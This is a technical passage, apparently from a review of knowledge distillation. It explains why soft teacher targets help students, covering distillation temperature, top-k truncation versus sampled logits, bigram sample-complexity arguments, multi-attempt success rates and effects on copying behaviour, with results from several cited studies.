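When a phrase appears in many documents, its one-hot labels average toward the distribution of words that can follow it, but repeated passes over one document don't produce that average. If "I work at" is followed by "restaurant" in a passage, every pass gives the label "restaurant", and the student can end up memorizing the passage. A soft target still gives "hospital" a probability of 0.4 on the sixteenth pass, provided the teacher hasn't memorized the passage itself. Soft targets can therefore help more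 as text repeats, even though repetition gives the teacher no new contexts to label.

A neural network also learns about a context from similar ones, so varied text helps one-hot training too, as long as the student represents similar contexts in similar ways. Soft targets should have the largest advantage over one-hot labels in contexts that are both rare and unlike anything else in the student's text.

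### Long training on varied images

Data augmentation varies an image model's training inputs without collecting more data, by cropping, flipping or distorting each photograph differently on every pass. A severe crop can make the original label wrong, for example by removing the labeled animal, but a teacher can produce a new label for the altered image.

In *Knowledge distillation: A good teacher is patient and consistent*, Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021) treated distillation as matching the teacher's function at as many inputs as possible. They gave the student and teacher the same altered version of each image and trained the student for far longer than is normal with ordinary labels. On datasets of several sizes, the student eventually matched the teacher's performance. In one case, a ResNet-50 matched a much larger ResNet-152x2.

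In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Samuel Stanton and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion the same year. They found that students often failed to match their teachers' predictions closely, even when both networks had the same architecture and an exact copy was possible in principle. They attributed this mainly to the difficulty of optimization, since students also failed to match their teachers on the training images.

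Stanton and colleagues then added artificially generated images to the student's training set, which made the student match its teacher more closely. As the match improved, the student's accuracy on real test images fell when the teacher was a single network of the same design, but rose when the teacher was an ensemble of three networks. A close match is useful if the teacher is better than the student would otherwise be. When the two have the same design, the student's gain may depend on small departures from the teacher, as in the theories of self-distillation, and more transfer data can remove those departures.

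Beyer and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Busbridge and colleagues, who found that distillation loses its advantage in very long training. Busbridge and colleagues discuss the conflict but say they are unsure of its cause. Their language experiments already met the consistency requirement, because teacher and student always processed the same unaltered text. But the image students saw a small set of examples many times, while the language students saw a large amount of text with little repetition. An image also usually has one clearly correct label, whereas text can continue in many ways. The network designs also differed.

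A likely explanation is the amount of new evidence in the labels. When a program alters a photograph for the thousandth time, the ordinary label adds no information, but the teacher's output for the altered image can. Each new passage of text, however, contains tokens that are further samples from the true distribution, and ordinary training on them can produce a student that outperforms an imperfect teacher. If this explanation is right, long distillation should also help language models when new text runs out, which fits Cai and colleagues' results on repeated text. None of these studies varied repetition alone across both images and language, so the other differences between them could also matter.

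### Choosing inputs for the student

Text has no simple equivalent of cropping, because changing a word can change what should come next. Cai and colleagues instead changed the numerical inputs to both the teacher and the student. Their most successful method, which they call adjacent blending, made each input position a weighted mixture of two neighboring tokens. The student matched the teacher's predictions on these blended inputs for the first 30% of training, then trained on normal text.

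Compared with ordinary distillation, this lowered the loss by 0.025 for the 135-million-parameter student and by 0.020 for a 500-million-parameter student. The smaller student's improvement was about one and a half times the gain from ordinary distillation over corpus tokens. The method fit twice as much text into the blended stage, but the gain remained when the researchers gave both students the same text. Without a teacher, the same blending made the student's loss 0.03 higher than ordinary training did.

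The gain may come more from varied targets than from varied inputs, as it did in another of the researchers' methods. That method adds small random amounts of eight other tokens to each input token. When the researchers added this noise only to the teacher's inputs, the student kept about 90% of that method's gain, although it saw only normal text. When they added it only to the student's inputs, the student kept about a third.

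The noise also made the teacher less certain, but this doesn't fully explain the improvement. Raising the temperature of the teacher's normal predictions to give the same average entropy improved the loss by at most 0.003. Cai and colleagues then averaged four noisy teacher predictions at each position, which makes the target less random without changing its expected value. The gain fell from 0.012 to 0.008, though it should have risen if soft targets helped only by reducing noise. They suggest that random variation stops the student from fitting unstable details of the teacher's predictions, which would be a form of regularization. The drop in the gain is about as large as the variation between runs, so it is only weak evidence.

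More extreme changes to the text helped less. Replacing 15% of the tokens with random ones for both models produced a gain of only 0.003. A teacher can label any input, but a student can learn little about normal language from the teacher's predictions on badly damaged text.

Text generated by a teacher also provides new contexts, and it is much closer to normal language. These new contexts may be one reason Kim and colleagues' students improved even though their real text was fixed. Without generated text, a fresh student trained on the same 200 million tokens would see only the contexts its teacher had seen.

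Developers can also select real text for distillation. MiniPLM, a method from 2025, uses the teacher to change how often different texts appear in pretraining. Goyal and colleagues point out that people have mostly chosen today's pretraining text for its value in ordinary training. They suggest building collections specifically for distillation, but did not test this idea. The argument about repeated contexts implies that such a collection should contain fewer passages with the same familiar phrases and more contexts that are rare in the student's text but where the teacher still predicts accurately.

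## Temperature and how much of the distribution to keep

Before the student trains on the teacher's distribution for each context, developers can flatten or sharpen it with a temperature, or discard most of its tokens to save storage. The effect of each change on the student is evidence about which part of a soft target the student learns from.

### The softened softmax

With a distillation temperature τ, the softmax becomes

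p_τ(v) = exp(z_v / τ) / Σ_u exp(z_u / τ).

Dividing the teacher's logits by a temperature τ before the softmax is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to sum to 1. In the running example, the teacher's probabilities for "hospital", "restaurant", "gym" and "school" are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A temperature of 0.5 squares them, which gives about 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03 after rescaling. A temperature of 2 takes their square roots, which gives about 0.33, 0.28, 0.23 and 0.16 after rescaling.

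Hinton and colleagues soften both models during training but run the finished student at a temperature of 1. With q_τ as the teacher's softened distribution, the soft-target loss is

L = −τ² Σ_v q_τ(v) log p_τ(v).

Some formulas, including the one in Goyal and colleagues' paper, soften only the teacher's probabilities. The student's unsoftened probabilities then have to match the softened ones, so at τ = 2 a student that matched them exactly would give "school" a probability of 0.16 instead of 0.10.

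A program that generates text from a trained model also often divides the logits by a temperature before drawing each token. This sampling temperature uses the same formula as the distillation temperature, but it affects only which tokens the program draws, whereas the distillation temperature affects what the student learns.

### Why a high temperature amounts to matching logits

When both models share a temperature, the gradient of the cross-entropy, before multiplying by τ², is

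(1/τ) × (p_τ(v) − q_τ(v)).

The factor 1/τ comes from dividing the logits by τ. The difference in the second bracket also shrinks as τ rises, because both distributions approach the uniform one. To see how fast it shrinks, let z_v and y_v be the student's and teacher's logits, each shifted to average zero over the N tokens. If τ is much larger than the logits, exp(z_v/τ) is close to 1 + z_v/τ, so

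p_τ(v) ≈ (1 + z_v/τ) / (N + Σ_u z_u/τ) = 1/N + z_v/(Nτ).

The sum in the denominator vanishes because the logits average zero. The teacher's probability has the same form, with y_v in place of z_v. Subtracting one from the other cancels the 1/N and gives the high-temperature gradient from the discussion of dark knowledge:

(z_v − y_v) / (Nτ²).

At τ = 10, gradients are therefore roughly 100 times smaller than the logit differences alone would give. Without a correction, raising τ in a mixed loss would also reduce the influence of the soft target relative to the corpus token. Multiplying by τ² keeps the balance roughly constant. The gradient is then (z_v − y_v)/N, which is exactly the gradient of

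(1/2N) Σ_v (z_v − y_v)².

Distillation at a very high temperature amounts to minimizing the squared difference between the teacher's and student's logits. Caruana and his collaborators had already trained students this way, and Hinton and colleagues showed that this method was a special case of distillation.

The table shows the gradients, including the τ² factor, for an untrained student that gives each of the four words a probability of 0.25.

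| Temperature | hospital | restaurant | gym | school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.142 | −0.025 | +0.058 | +0.108 |
| 1 | −0.150 | −0.050 | +0.050 | +0.150 |
| 2 | −0.151 | −0.064 | +0.040 | +0.175 |
| 10 | −0.149 | −0.074 | +0.029 | +0.194 |
| High-temperature limit | −0.148 | −0.076 | +0.025 | +0.199 |

The correction for "hospital" barely changes with temperature, but the correction for "school", the least likely word, nearly doubles between the first row and the last.

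The effect is much stronger with a full vocabulary, because almost every token is implausible in any given context. Suppose a teacher gives one answer a probability of 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 evenly among the others. With ten possible answers, as for handwritten digits, the top answer still has a probability of 0.77 at τ = 2. With 32,168 tokens, the vocabulary size in Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, its probability is only 0.05. An even spread is the extreme case, since real teachers concentrate the remainder on fewer tokens, but it shows why a temperature of 20, which worked for digits, could be far too high for language. In the high-temperature limit, the four plausible words in the running example would account for only 4 of 32,168 equally weighted logits.

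### The best temperature for pretraining

The dark-knowledge explanation implies that raising the temperature τ should help, while the sampling-noise explanation implies that τ = 1 should be best when the teacher is accurate.

Early evidence from speech recognition weakly favored higher temperatures. Hinton and colleagues tried temperatures of 1, 2, 5 and 10 and produced a single model with more than 80% of the accuracy gain of a ten-model ensemble. They note that another group, which distilled at τ = 1, closed only 28% of the gap in error between its small and large models. However, the two projects used different models and data.

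Busbridge and colleagues tested temperatures from 0.5 to 10 in language pretraining, using students with 198 million to 1.82 billion parameters and teachers with 546 million to 7.75 billion. At every size, a temperature of 1 gave the lowest cross-entropy. Temperatures above 3 made the students worse, especially the smaller ones, and temperatures below 1 also hurt. They argue that a classifier's probabilities for wrong answers show how categories relate to one correct label, whereas in language the student has to learn the ambiguity itself.

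The teachers' probabilities were also accurate, at least for the tokens they ranked first. In a separate test of seven teacher sizes, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was only 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points. The result therefore fits the sampling-noise explanation.

A plausible reason that high temperatures harm small students more is that these students can't match their teachers exactly. A high temperature gives more weight to errors on tokens that almost never come next, so a small student uses some of its limited capacity to reduce those errors and predicts the plausible tokens less well.

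The test somewhat favors τ = 1. Cross-entropy on real text measures the accuracy of the student's ordinary probabilities, and training at τ = 1 optimizes nearly the same thing when the teacher is accurate. A higher temperature could in principle teach useful similarities while slightly raising cross-entropy, and it would then rank as worse in this sweep.

### Higher temperatures in fine-tuning

Most research on distilling large language models has kept τ = 1. Luong and Chen (2026) question this default in *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation*. They note that Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush found in 2016 that τ = 1 worked best on language tasks, and that later methods mostly left temperature out. They argue that keeping τ = 1 has made forward KL look worse than it is in comparisons with reverse KL, which weights each token by the student's probability instead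 of the teacher's.

Temperature affects the two divergences differently. With forward KL, the softened teacher distribution is the target, so raising τ changes the probabilities the student has to match. With reverse KL, the gradient is

(p_τ(v) / τ²) × (Δ_v − Δ̄),

where Δ_v is the student's logit minus the teacher's, and Δ̄ is the average of these differences, weighted by the student's softened probabilities. The differences themselves don't depend on τ. Temperature changes only the size of the gradient and how evenly the student's weights are spread over the vocabulary. At very high temperatures, both divergences have the same gradient and reduce to matching logits.

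Luong and Chen tested this on instruction-following, in which a model learns to answer written requests. They trained the GPT-2 and OPT models for 20 passes over about 14,000 examples, after fine-tuning each teacher on the same dataset. They scored the students' answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the student's answer in the same order. The table gives averages over five benchmarks. The temperature above 1 is the one that gave the best results.

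| Teacher and student | Divergence | Score at τ = 1 | Score at a higher τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5B to 0.12B | Forward KL | 16.7 | 21.1 |
| GPT-2, 1.5B to 0.12B | Reverse KL | 19.3 | 19.9 |
| OPT, 6.7B to 1.3B | Forward KL | 20.9 | 24.1 |
| OPT, 6.7B to 1.3B | Reverse KL | 21.1 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B to 1B | Forward KL | 22.9 | 26.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B to 1B | Reverse KL | 27.2 | 26.0 |

Forward KL improved by more than three points in every case, far more than the variation between runs. A language-model judge also compared OPT students trained at a higher temperature with their τ = 1 counterparts. Counting ties as half a win, the higher-temperature student won 57.7% of comparisons with forward KL and 42.3% with reverse KL.

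The further conclusion that forward KL beats reverse KL at the right temperature holds for the GPT-2 and OPT models but not for Llama 3.2, where reverse KL at τ = 1 had the best average of all the methods tested. The supposed weakness of forward KL at τ = 1 also depends on the setting. In Busbridge and colleagues' pretraining comparison, forward KL gave a cross-entropy of 2.42 nats (natural-log units), lower than the 2.70 from reverse KL.

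These results are compatible with a best temperature of 1 for pretraining, because the fine-tuning experiments differ in ways that favor a higher temperature. A teacher fine-tuned on a small dataset is likely to be overconfident about that data, and softening its probabilities could make them more accurate. Training the student for twenty passes over the data also makes overfitting more likely, so flatter targets may help as regularization.

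The sampling temperature may also matter. The researchers generated answers at temperature 1, where a student that gives implausible tokens slightly too much probability will sometimes draw one and spoil the rest of its answer. Training at a higher τ puts more weight on getting those tokens' logits right. Sampling at a lower temperature would also make such tokens rarer, without any change to training, so part of the gain could disappear.

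### How the teacher's training changes the best temperature

In image classification, the best temperature depends heavily on how the teacher was trained. Frank and Davis (2026), in *A Unified Revisit of Temperature in Classification-Based Knowledge Distillation*, compared nine temperatures from 1 to 40. When they briefly fine-tuned teachers pretrained on ImageNet and trained the students for a long time, temperatures of 10 or more often worked best, though the gains could be modest. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50 teacher, a ResNet-18 student starting from random weights reached 84.2% accuracy at τ = 1 and 85.0% at τ = 20. With teachers trained from scratch on the target dataset, τ = 1 was often best.

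Frank and Davis attribute the difference to what the teachers have learned about the relationships between classes. As they fine-tuned a pretrained teacher for longer, its probabilities became closer to one-hot, but the little probability left for the wrong answers became more evenly divided among them. Raising the temperature of such a teacher produces something close to label smoothing. Longer fine-tuning also made the students worse and reduced the advantage of high temperatures.

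High temperatures did more than flatten the targets. At τ = 10, the teacher's probabilities for the top class and the others differed by less than 0.01, and those of the lowest-ranked classes differed by less than 0.0001. Students trained on these targets were still more accurate than students trained with label smoothing of the same entropy, so the tiny differences contained useful information.

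An experiment with bird photographs supports the same explanation. Frank and Davis built two datasets, each with 52 classes and 30 training images per class. One used bird classes from ImageNet, and the other divided some of those classes into finer ones, such as black-billed and green magpies. Higher temperatures helped on the first dataset and hurt on the second, where the teacher had not learned the finer distinctions in pretraining.

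With plain stochastic gradient descent, low temperatures did better in short runs and high ones in long runs, while the AdamW optimizer was much less sensitive. This may be partly because the paper's loss has no τ² factor, so raising the temperature shrinks the gradients. Plain gradient descent then takes smaller steps, whereas AdamW largely corrects for the gradients' overall size.

These experiments are good evidence for dark knowledge in images, but a language teacher already gives plausible continuations substantial probability at τ = 1.

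### Setting the temperature for each token

If the best temperature depends on how ambiguous a context is, a fixed value for all contexts is a compromise. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EGAD*, set it separately at each position with the formula

τ = 1 + 4 / (1 + e^(−H)),

where H is the entropy of the teacher's distribution. They intended to keep τ close to 1 where the teacher is confident and raise it toward 5 where the teacher is uncertain. But entropy is never negative, so the formula never gives a temperature below 3. For "I work at", with an entropy of 1.28 nats, it gives about 4.1.

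In instruction-following tests with a 2.7-billion-parameter student, removing the adaptive temperature lowered ROUGE-L by 0.5 to 0.7 points on each of five benchmarks. Every position has a temperature between 3 and 5, so the benefit could come from using a high temperature rather than from varying it.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning While Staying Curious*, use a narrower range of temperatures, from 1.1 to 1.5. They aim to stop a model from becoming overconfident while it trains on worked solutions to mathematics problems. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student, and they soften only the teacher's probabilities. At each position, the program searches for the temperature that raises the teacher's entropy by a chosen amount, from about 0.04 nats where the teacher is nearly certain to 0.5 nats where it is very uncertain.

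Average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 48.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, 49.8% with self-distillation without adaptive temperature, and 51.0% with the full method. This is better evidence that varying the temperature can help, although the method was meant to keep the model's answers diverse for later training, not to match a better teacher.

Both methods raise the temperature most in open-ended contexts, so neither tests the dark-knowledge prediction that softening helps most where the teacher is nearly certain.

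### Storing the teacher's outputs

A temperature changes the teacher's probabilities but keeps all of them, so saving the outputs for reuse takes a lot of storage. With 32,168 tokens in the vocabulary and four bytes per probability, each position in the text takes about 129 kilobytes. Busbridge and colleagues calculate that saving the full outputs for about 2 trillion tokens of text would take about 260 petabytes, roughly as much data as the Large Hadron Collider collected in its first ten years. Keeping only 128 tokens per position, with two more bytes to identify each, would take about 1.5 petabytes.

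Top-k truncation saves space by keeping only the probabilities of the k most likely tokens, setting the rest to zero and rescaling. Top-p truncation keeps just enough of the most likely tokens for their probabilities to add up to at least p. Busbridge and colleagues found that keeping the top 128 tokens raised the student's cross-entropy by 0.11 nats, equivalent to about 12% higher perplexity. Top-p truncation with p = 0.9 raised cross-entropy by 0.13 nats.

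Truncation does this damage because it makes the targets wrong in the same direction every time. If the program keeps only the top two words after "I work at", the target becomes 0.57 for "hospital", 0.43 for "restaurant", and zero for "gym" and "school". The student learns to give those two words zero probability. More text can't correct this, because every occurrence of the phrase has the same two zeros.

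In the extreme case, k = 1, the student learns to predict the teacher's top choice with certainty. When Busbridge and colleagues trained 198-million-parameter students this way, the students were overconfident about real text. Increasing the training text from about 4 billion to 128 billion tokens made them more overconfident, whereas students trained on full distributions became better calibrated.

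Adding corpus tokens to the loss removed almost all of the harm from top-128 truncation. With a weight of α = 0.7 on the truncated soft target and 0.3 on the corpus token, cross-entropy was within 0.01 nats of the result with the full distribution. In the two-word example, the blended target averages 0.52, 0.39, 0.06 and 0.03 over many occurrences, so "gym" and "school" still have too little probability, but no longer zero. If the tokens outside the top 128 together have 2% of the true probability, this remaining error raises an ideal student's cross-entropy by about 0.01 nats, which is consistent with the measured result.

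The repair also helps show which information in a soft target is useful. Corpus tokens contain nothing about how the teacher ranks the tokens that truncation removed, so if the student had needed that ranking, they could not have restored it so easily. Most of the harm must therefore have come from the false zeros, not from losing dark knowledge about very unlikely tokens. This applies to cross-entropy, and knowledge of rare tokens could matter more for tasks that the average loss hardly reflects.

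### Sampling from the teacher instead

Random sampling avoids the false zeros. The program draws k tokens from the teacher's distribution, with repeats allowed, and gives each token a probability equal to its share of the draws. "School" appears in about one draw in ten, and the target's expected value is exactly the teacher's distribution. Any single target is noisy, and in the running example its expected squared distance from the teacher's probabilities is 0.70/k. At k = 256 this is about 0.003, compared with 0.096 for top-two truncation. Unlike the truncation error, the sampling noise averages out over more text.

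In *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025), Anshumann and colleagues proposed this kind of sampling for pretraining because saved top-k probabilities give the student a biased estimate of the teacher's distribution. Zhang and Li's random gradient estimates use the same principle.

Google DeepMind used a variant for Gemma 3, with 256 sampled tokens per position. The largest Gemma 3 model trained on 14 trillion tokens. Storing the teacher's full output over the 262,000-token vocabulary at every position would take almost 15 exabytes, at four bytes per entry. Storing only 256 entries per position would take about 25 petabytes, including three extra bytes per entry to identify the token.

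The published description suggests that the sampled tokens keep the teacher's own probabilities, up to rescaling. If so, the targets are still somewhat biased toward likely tokens, which are sampled more often and also have a larger probability once sampled. For example, if the teacher gives four words after "I work at" probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, sampling two different words and rescaling their probabilities would give average targets of 0.46, 0.31, 0.17 and 0.06.

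With 256 samples, the bias is negligible for plausible tokens because the sample nearly always includes them. But a token with a probability of 1 in 25,600 enters the sample only about 1% of the time, and rescaling then hardly increases its probability, so its average target is about 1% of what it should be. This method therefore removes much of the far tail, though less abruptly than top-k truncation.

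Goyal and colleagues, who describe the same sampling and rescaling procedure, compared samples of 1, 128, 256 and 1,024 tokens with the full distribution. All the larger samples did better than a single token, but results did not differ consistently between 128 tokens, 1,024 tokens and the whole vocabulary. For the tasks they measured, most of the information the student could use was therefore in tokens likely enough to appear in a sample of 128.

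Even a single sampled token worked better than ordinary pretraining. This is very different from training on the teacher's top choice, which also has k = 1, because a sampled target is sometimes "gym" or "school". Lower sampling noise alone can't easily explain the improvement, since one token drawn from an accurate teacher is as noisy as one from the corpus. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the teacher filters out odd tokens in the original text, such as errors to which it assigns very low probability. If the loss also included the corpus token, as in their general formula for distillation, the student would have had two samples of the next token at each position, which would also have reduced the noise.

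## Open-ended and predictable next tokens

The same temperature or truncation rule usually applies to every position in a text, but a soft target can add more information at some positions than at others. After "I work at", the corpus has just one of many valid next words, while a good teacher gives probabilities for all of them. After "2+3=", the next token is almost always "5". A perfect teacher gives "5" a probability close to 1, so its soft target is nearly identical to the one-hot target and adds almost nothing.

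An imperfect teacher can do harm there, as Goyal and colleagues argue. Suppose a teacher gives the correct token, "5", a probability of 0.97 and divides the rest among wrong digits. If the student already gives "5" a probability of 0.98, the corpus token produces a gradient entry of −0.02, which raises the logit for "5". The soft target produces an entry of +0.01, which lowers that logit and moves the student toward the teacher's less accurate prediction.

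### The bigram model

Goyal and colleagues study this difference in a bigram model, where the next token depends only on the current one. For a vocabulary of k tokens, a k-by-k table describes the whole language. Row i gives the probability π_ij that each token j follows token i. A token with many possible successors is like "I work at", and a token with only one is like "2+3=".

The proof compares how many two-token sequences a student needs to learn the table. The distilled student has an exact teacher, so the soft target gives it the whole of row i the first time token i starts a sequence. It therefore needs to see each token only once as the first token, which makes this the coupon collector's problem. If every cereal box contains one of k equally common coupons, a collector needs about k log k boxes to find them all.

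A student that learns from corpus tokens has to estimate each row by counting. After n occurrences of token i, the observed frequency of successor j has a variance of π_ij(1 − π_ij)/n, and its expected absolute error is at most the square root of that. For a row with p possible successors, the expected total error is therefore at most

Σ_j √(π_ij(1 − π_ij)/n) ≤ √(p/n),

where the last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. To bring the total error down to ε, p/ε² occurrences are enough. Goyal and colleagues conclude that one-hot training needs about p/ε² times as many samples as distillation.

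The table applies both sides of the inequality to four rows, with ε = 0.1.

| Row | Possible successors (p) | p/ε² | Occurrences needed using the exact sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2+3=", always "5" | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 | 3 | 300 | 12 |
| "I work at" (0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1) | 4 | 400 | 272 |
| 64 equally likely tokens | 64 | 6,400 | 6,300 |

The simple formula is accurate for evenly spread rows but gives far too high a value for predictable ones. When only one token can follow, both students learn the row's full distribution from a single occurrence.

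The overall ratio of p/ε² is also rough. The distilled student needs to see each token only once, but by the time the last few tokens have appeared, most of the others have appeared several times. These repeats help only the student that learns by counting. For 64 tokens with 64 successors each, the formal version of the proof implies a ratio of about 2,200 instead of 6,400.

The proof gives numbers of samples that are sufficient, so it doesn't rule out a faster way to learn from one-hot targets. Zhao and Zhu give minimax rates, which no learning method can beat in the worst case. By these rates, reaching an average error of ε with A possible tokens takes on the order of A/ε times as many one-hot labels as soft ones. This ratio is smaller than Goyal and colleagues', whose proof makes every token equally likely to start a sequence. Zhao and Zhu allow some contexts to be much rarer than others,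 so the distilled student needs more samples to cover enough contexts.

Goyal and colleagues also tested small transformers with a vocabulary of 64 tokens, training the teacher on 16,000 sequences and the students on 8,000. The distilled student learned the nearly uniform rows from fewer samples than the student trained without distillation, but the two did equally well on rows with three to five likely successors. This matches the theory, although the teacher's extra data would also have helped most on the nearly uniform rows.

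### Repeated attempts at the same problem

If soft targets mainly teach a student about alternatives, they should help most when the student can try more than one. Goyal and colleagues tested this by giving models up to 16 attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt was correct.

Success over many attempts depends on how a model's correct answers are distributed across problems. Suppose two models are each correct on 3% of attempts. If one always solves the same three problems in a hundred and no others, it still solves only 3% of the problems with 16 attempts at each. If the other has a 3% chance on every problem, it solves about 39%.

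The students had 1 billion parameters and the teacher was Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and short programming problems (MBPP).

| Training | GSM8K, 1 attempt | GSM8K, 16 attempts | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 16 attempts | MBPP, 1 attempt | MBPP, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus tokens, 125 billion | 3.0 | 23.4 | 1.0 | 10.8 | 7.9 | 31.6 |
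| Mixed loss, α = 0.5, 125 billion | 2.2 | 26.0 | 0.8 | 14.6 | 12.8 | 41.0 |
| Mixed loss, α = 0.9, 125 billion | 3.1 | 27.0 | 1.6 | 17.4 | 13.6 | 40.9 |
| Corpus tokens, 250 billion | 4.4 | 27.0 | 2.4 | 16.3 | 11.9 | 39.6 |

On GSM8K, distillation raised the success rate within 16 attempts from 23% to 27% or 28% (the paper gives both figures) without clearly improving it on the first attempt. The student with α = 0.9 matched or beat one trained on twice as much text. On MBPP, the first attempt also improved, so greater variety can't fully explain the gains there.

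A higher sampling temperature also makes a model's answers more varied, so Goyal and colleagues compared the students at temperatures from 0 to 1.5. At any given first-attempt success rate, the student with α = 0.9 solved more problems in 16 attempts than the student trained on twice the text. Changing the sampling temperature therefore did not make up for the difference in training.

The teacher, Llama 3.1 8B, had trained on much more text than the students, but the gain on GSM8K and MBPP remained when teacher and student trained on the same text. It also remained after further training on worked solutions.

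### Why the best first guess is not the best set of guesses

Goyal and colleagues explain the pattern with three classifiers. A prompt has two possible correct answers, A with probability slightly above one half and B with probability slightly below. A third answer, C, is never correct. The table uses 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B.

| Classifier | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 4 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
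| Always answers A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Answers A or B equally often | 50% | 75% | 94% | nearly 100% |
| Answers A or C equally often | 30% | 45% | 56% | 60% |

Always choosing A is best for one attempt, but further attempts add nothing. Dividing the attempts between A and B is worse at first but much better with more attempts. Variety helps only if it includes the right alternatives, so the classifier that sometimes answers C never overtakes the one that always answers A.

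They also derive the best probability q for answer A when its true probability is p and the model has k attempts:

q/(1 − q) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/(k−1)).

Under the formula, the true probabilities are optimal only for two attempts, so it doesn't support their conclusion that success over many attempts requires accurate probabilities. For 16 attempts, the best probability for A falls from 0.6 to about 0.51, almost an even split. With many attempts, a model mostly needs to know which answers are plausible, and small errors in their probabilities matter little. A soft target shows the student which continuations are plausible at every open-ended position, while a corpus token identifies only one.

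### Copying from the context

Many tokens are predictable because they repeat something earlier in the text. If a report mentions "Dr Okafor" and later contains the word "Dr" again, "Okafor" is a likely next token even if the name never appeared in the training data. Transformers can learn to make such predictions with induction heads, a type of attention head, which is a component that lets a model use information from earlier positions. According to *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more probable as the next one.

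Goyal and colleagues added this kind of copying to their bigram model by making some tokens triggers. Within a sequence, the same token always follows a given trigger, but that token is chosen at random for each sequence. The student can't predict it the first time the trigger appears, but can then predict it with certainty by copying. In later appearances, the corpus token is always the right answer, whereas an imperfect teacher gives some probability to other tokens. In their experiment, distillation slowed or weakened the learning of this behavior.

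That experiment's settings probably exaggerated the harm. Goyal and colleagues used a temperature of 2, and their formula softens only the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives the correct token 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 evenly among the other 63 tokens, softening lowers the correct token's probability to 0.56. Most of the noise in this target comes from the temperature rather than the teacher's mistakes.

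Their 1-billion-parameter models are a fairer test because they used a temperature of 1. When the students trained on less text than the teacher's trillion tokens, distillation helped with tasks that required using information from the prompt, perhaps because the teacher had seen more varied examples of copying. This advantage shrank as the students trained on more text. When the students trained on the same trillion tokens as the teacher, the distilled student did worse than the ordinary one at finding a fact in a long text and at answering questions whose prompt contradicted common knowledge.

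The distilled student fell behind on the two tasks that most directly test whether a model can retrieve information from the prompt and rely on that information over what it learned in training. But it did better on another set of questions about a supplied passage, so distillation doesn't weaken every use of the prompt.

These tasks also measure copying performance without identifying the mechanism. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, 1.7-billion-parameter models with a separate copying component copied better than ordinary models, even though they had 4 induction heads on one test, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models. Weaker induction heads are a plausible cause of the distilled student's losses, but Goyal and colleagues observed the copying problem directly only in small models.

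### Dropping soft targets where the teacher is surest

If soft targets add nothing at predictable positions and sometimes do harm, one option is to omit them there. Goyal and colleagues removed the soft-target loss at the 15% of positions where the teacher's entropy was lowest, so the student learned only from corpus tokens at those positions. This improved results on the two tasks where distillation had fallen behind, but closed only part of the gap.

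Removing the soft targets from 15% of positions hardly changed the average score on a broad set of standard benchmarks, which was 34.1 with full distillation and 34.0 after the removal. Ordinary training scored 32.8. Removing the soft targets from 30% of positions lowered the average to 33.5 and helped on only one of the copying tasks. Most of the benefit on standard tasks therefore came from positions where the teacher was less certain.

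The remedy may be only partial because it misses some of the teacher's harmful errors. If a teacher fails to predict a copied token, it spreads probability over many tokens. Its entropy at that position is then high, so the program keeps the soft target. The program mostly drops soft targets that were already close to one-hot.

### Two models of faster training

The bigram model gives each context its own row, so it leaves open whether soft targets also help most at high entropy when contexts share weights. Xie and colleagues study this question in two other models, where distillation speeds up training but doesn't produce a better final student.

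Their first model is the generalized linear model described earlier, in which the student has access to only some of the teacher's inputs. Let x be the teacher's inputs, v the part that the student has, and y the label. The teacher predicts the label's true average, h(xᵀθ*), where h could be the logistic function. The student predicts h(vᵀγ), and its gradient is

(h(vᵀγ) − y) v with ordinary labels,

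(h(vᵀγ) − h(xᵀθ*)) v with soft targets.

The two have the same average, because y is on average equal to the teacher's prediction. Both methods therefore lead to the same best weights γ*. If C and C′ are the average squared sizes of the two gradients at γ*, written as matrices, then expanding the square gives

C − C′ = E[ Var(y | x) v vᵀ ].

After many training steps, the variance of the student's averaged weights is proportional to C with ordinary labels and to C′ with soft targets. Soft targets therefore reduce noise by an amount that depends on how uncertain the label is given the teacher's inputs. The student's own uncertainty can be a misleading guide to this amount, as two extreme cases show.

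Suppose every label is a fair coin toss, so the teacher and student both predict 0.5. The squared error is always 0.25 with ordinary labels and zero with soft targets. Now suppose that half the inputs always have the label 1 and the other half always have 0, but the student lacks the information to tell them apart. It still predicts 0.5, while the teacher correctly predicts 1 or 0. The squared error is 0.25 with either kind of target, so distillation removes no noise. A small language model could be in the second situation when the next token depends on a detail that only its teacher can track.

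The second model has no random labels. The student looks for a vector u whose product uuᵀ is as close as possible to a given matrix M. The best solution lies along M's leading eigenvector, the direction with the largest eigenvalue λ₁. During training, gradient descent has to shrink the parts of u that lie along the other eigenvectors. Near the end, with a learning rate of η, each step multiplies the part along eigenvector i by about

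1 − η(λ₁ − λ_i).

The teacher is an approximation of M that keeps the r largest eigenvalues and sets the rest to zero. For the discarded directions, the factor falls to 1 − ηλ₁. If λ₁ is 1, a discarded eigenvalue is 0.65 and η is 0.1, shrinking that part of u by a factor of 100 takes about 44 steps with the teacher and 129 without. But the teacher doesn't speed up shrinking in the directions it keeps. If λ₂ is 0.8 and the teacher keeps it, the same reduction in its direction takes about 228 steps either way.

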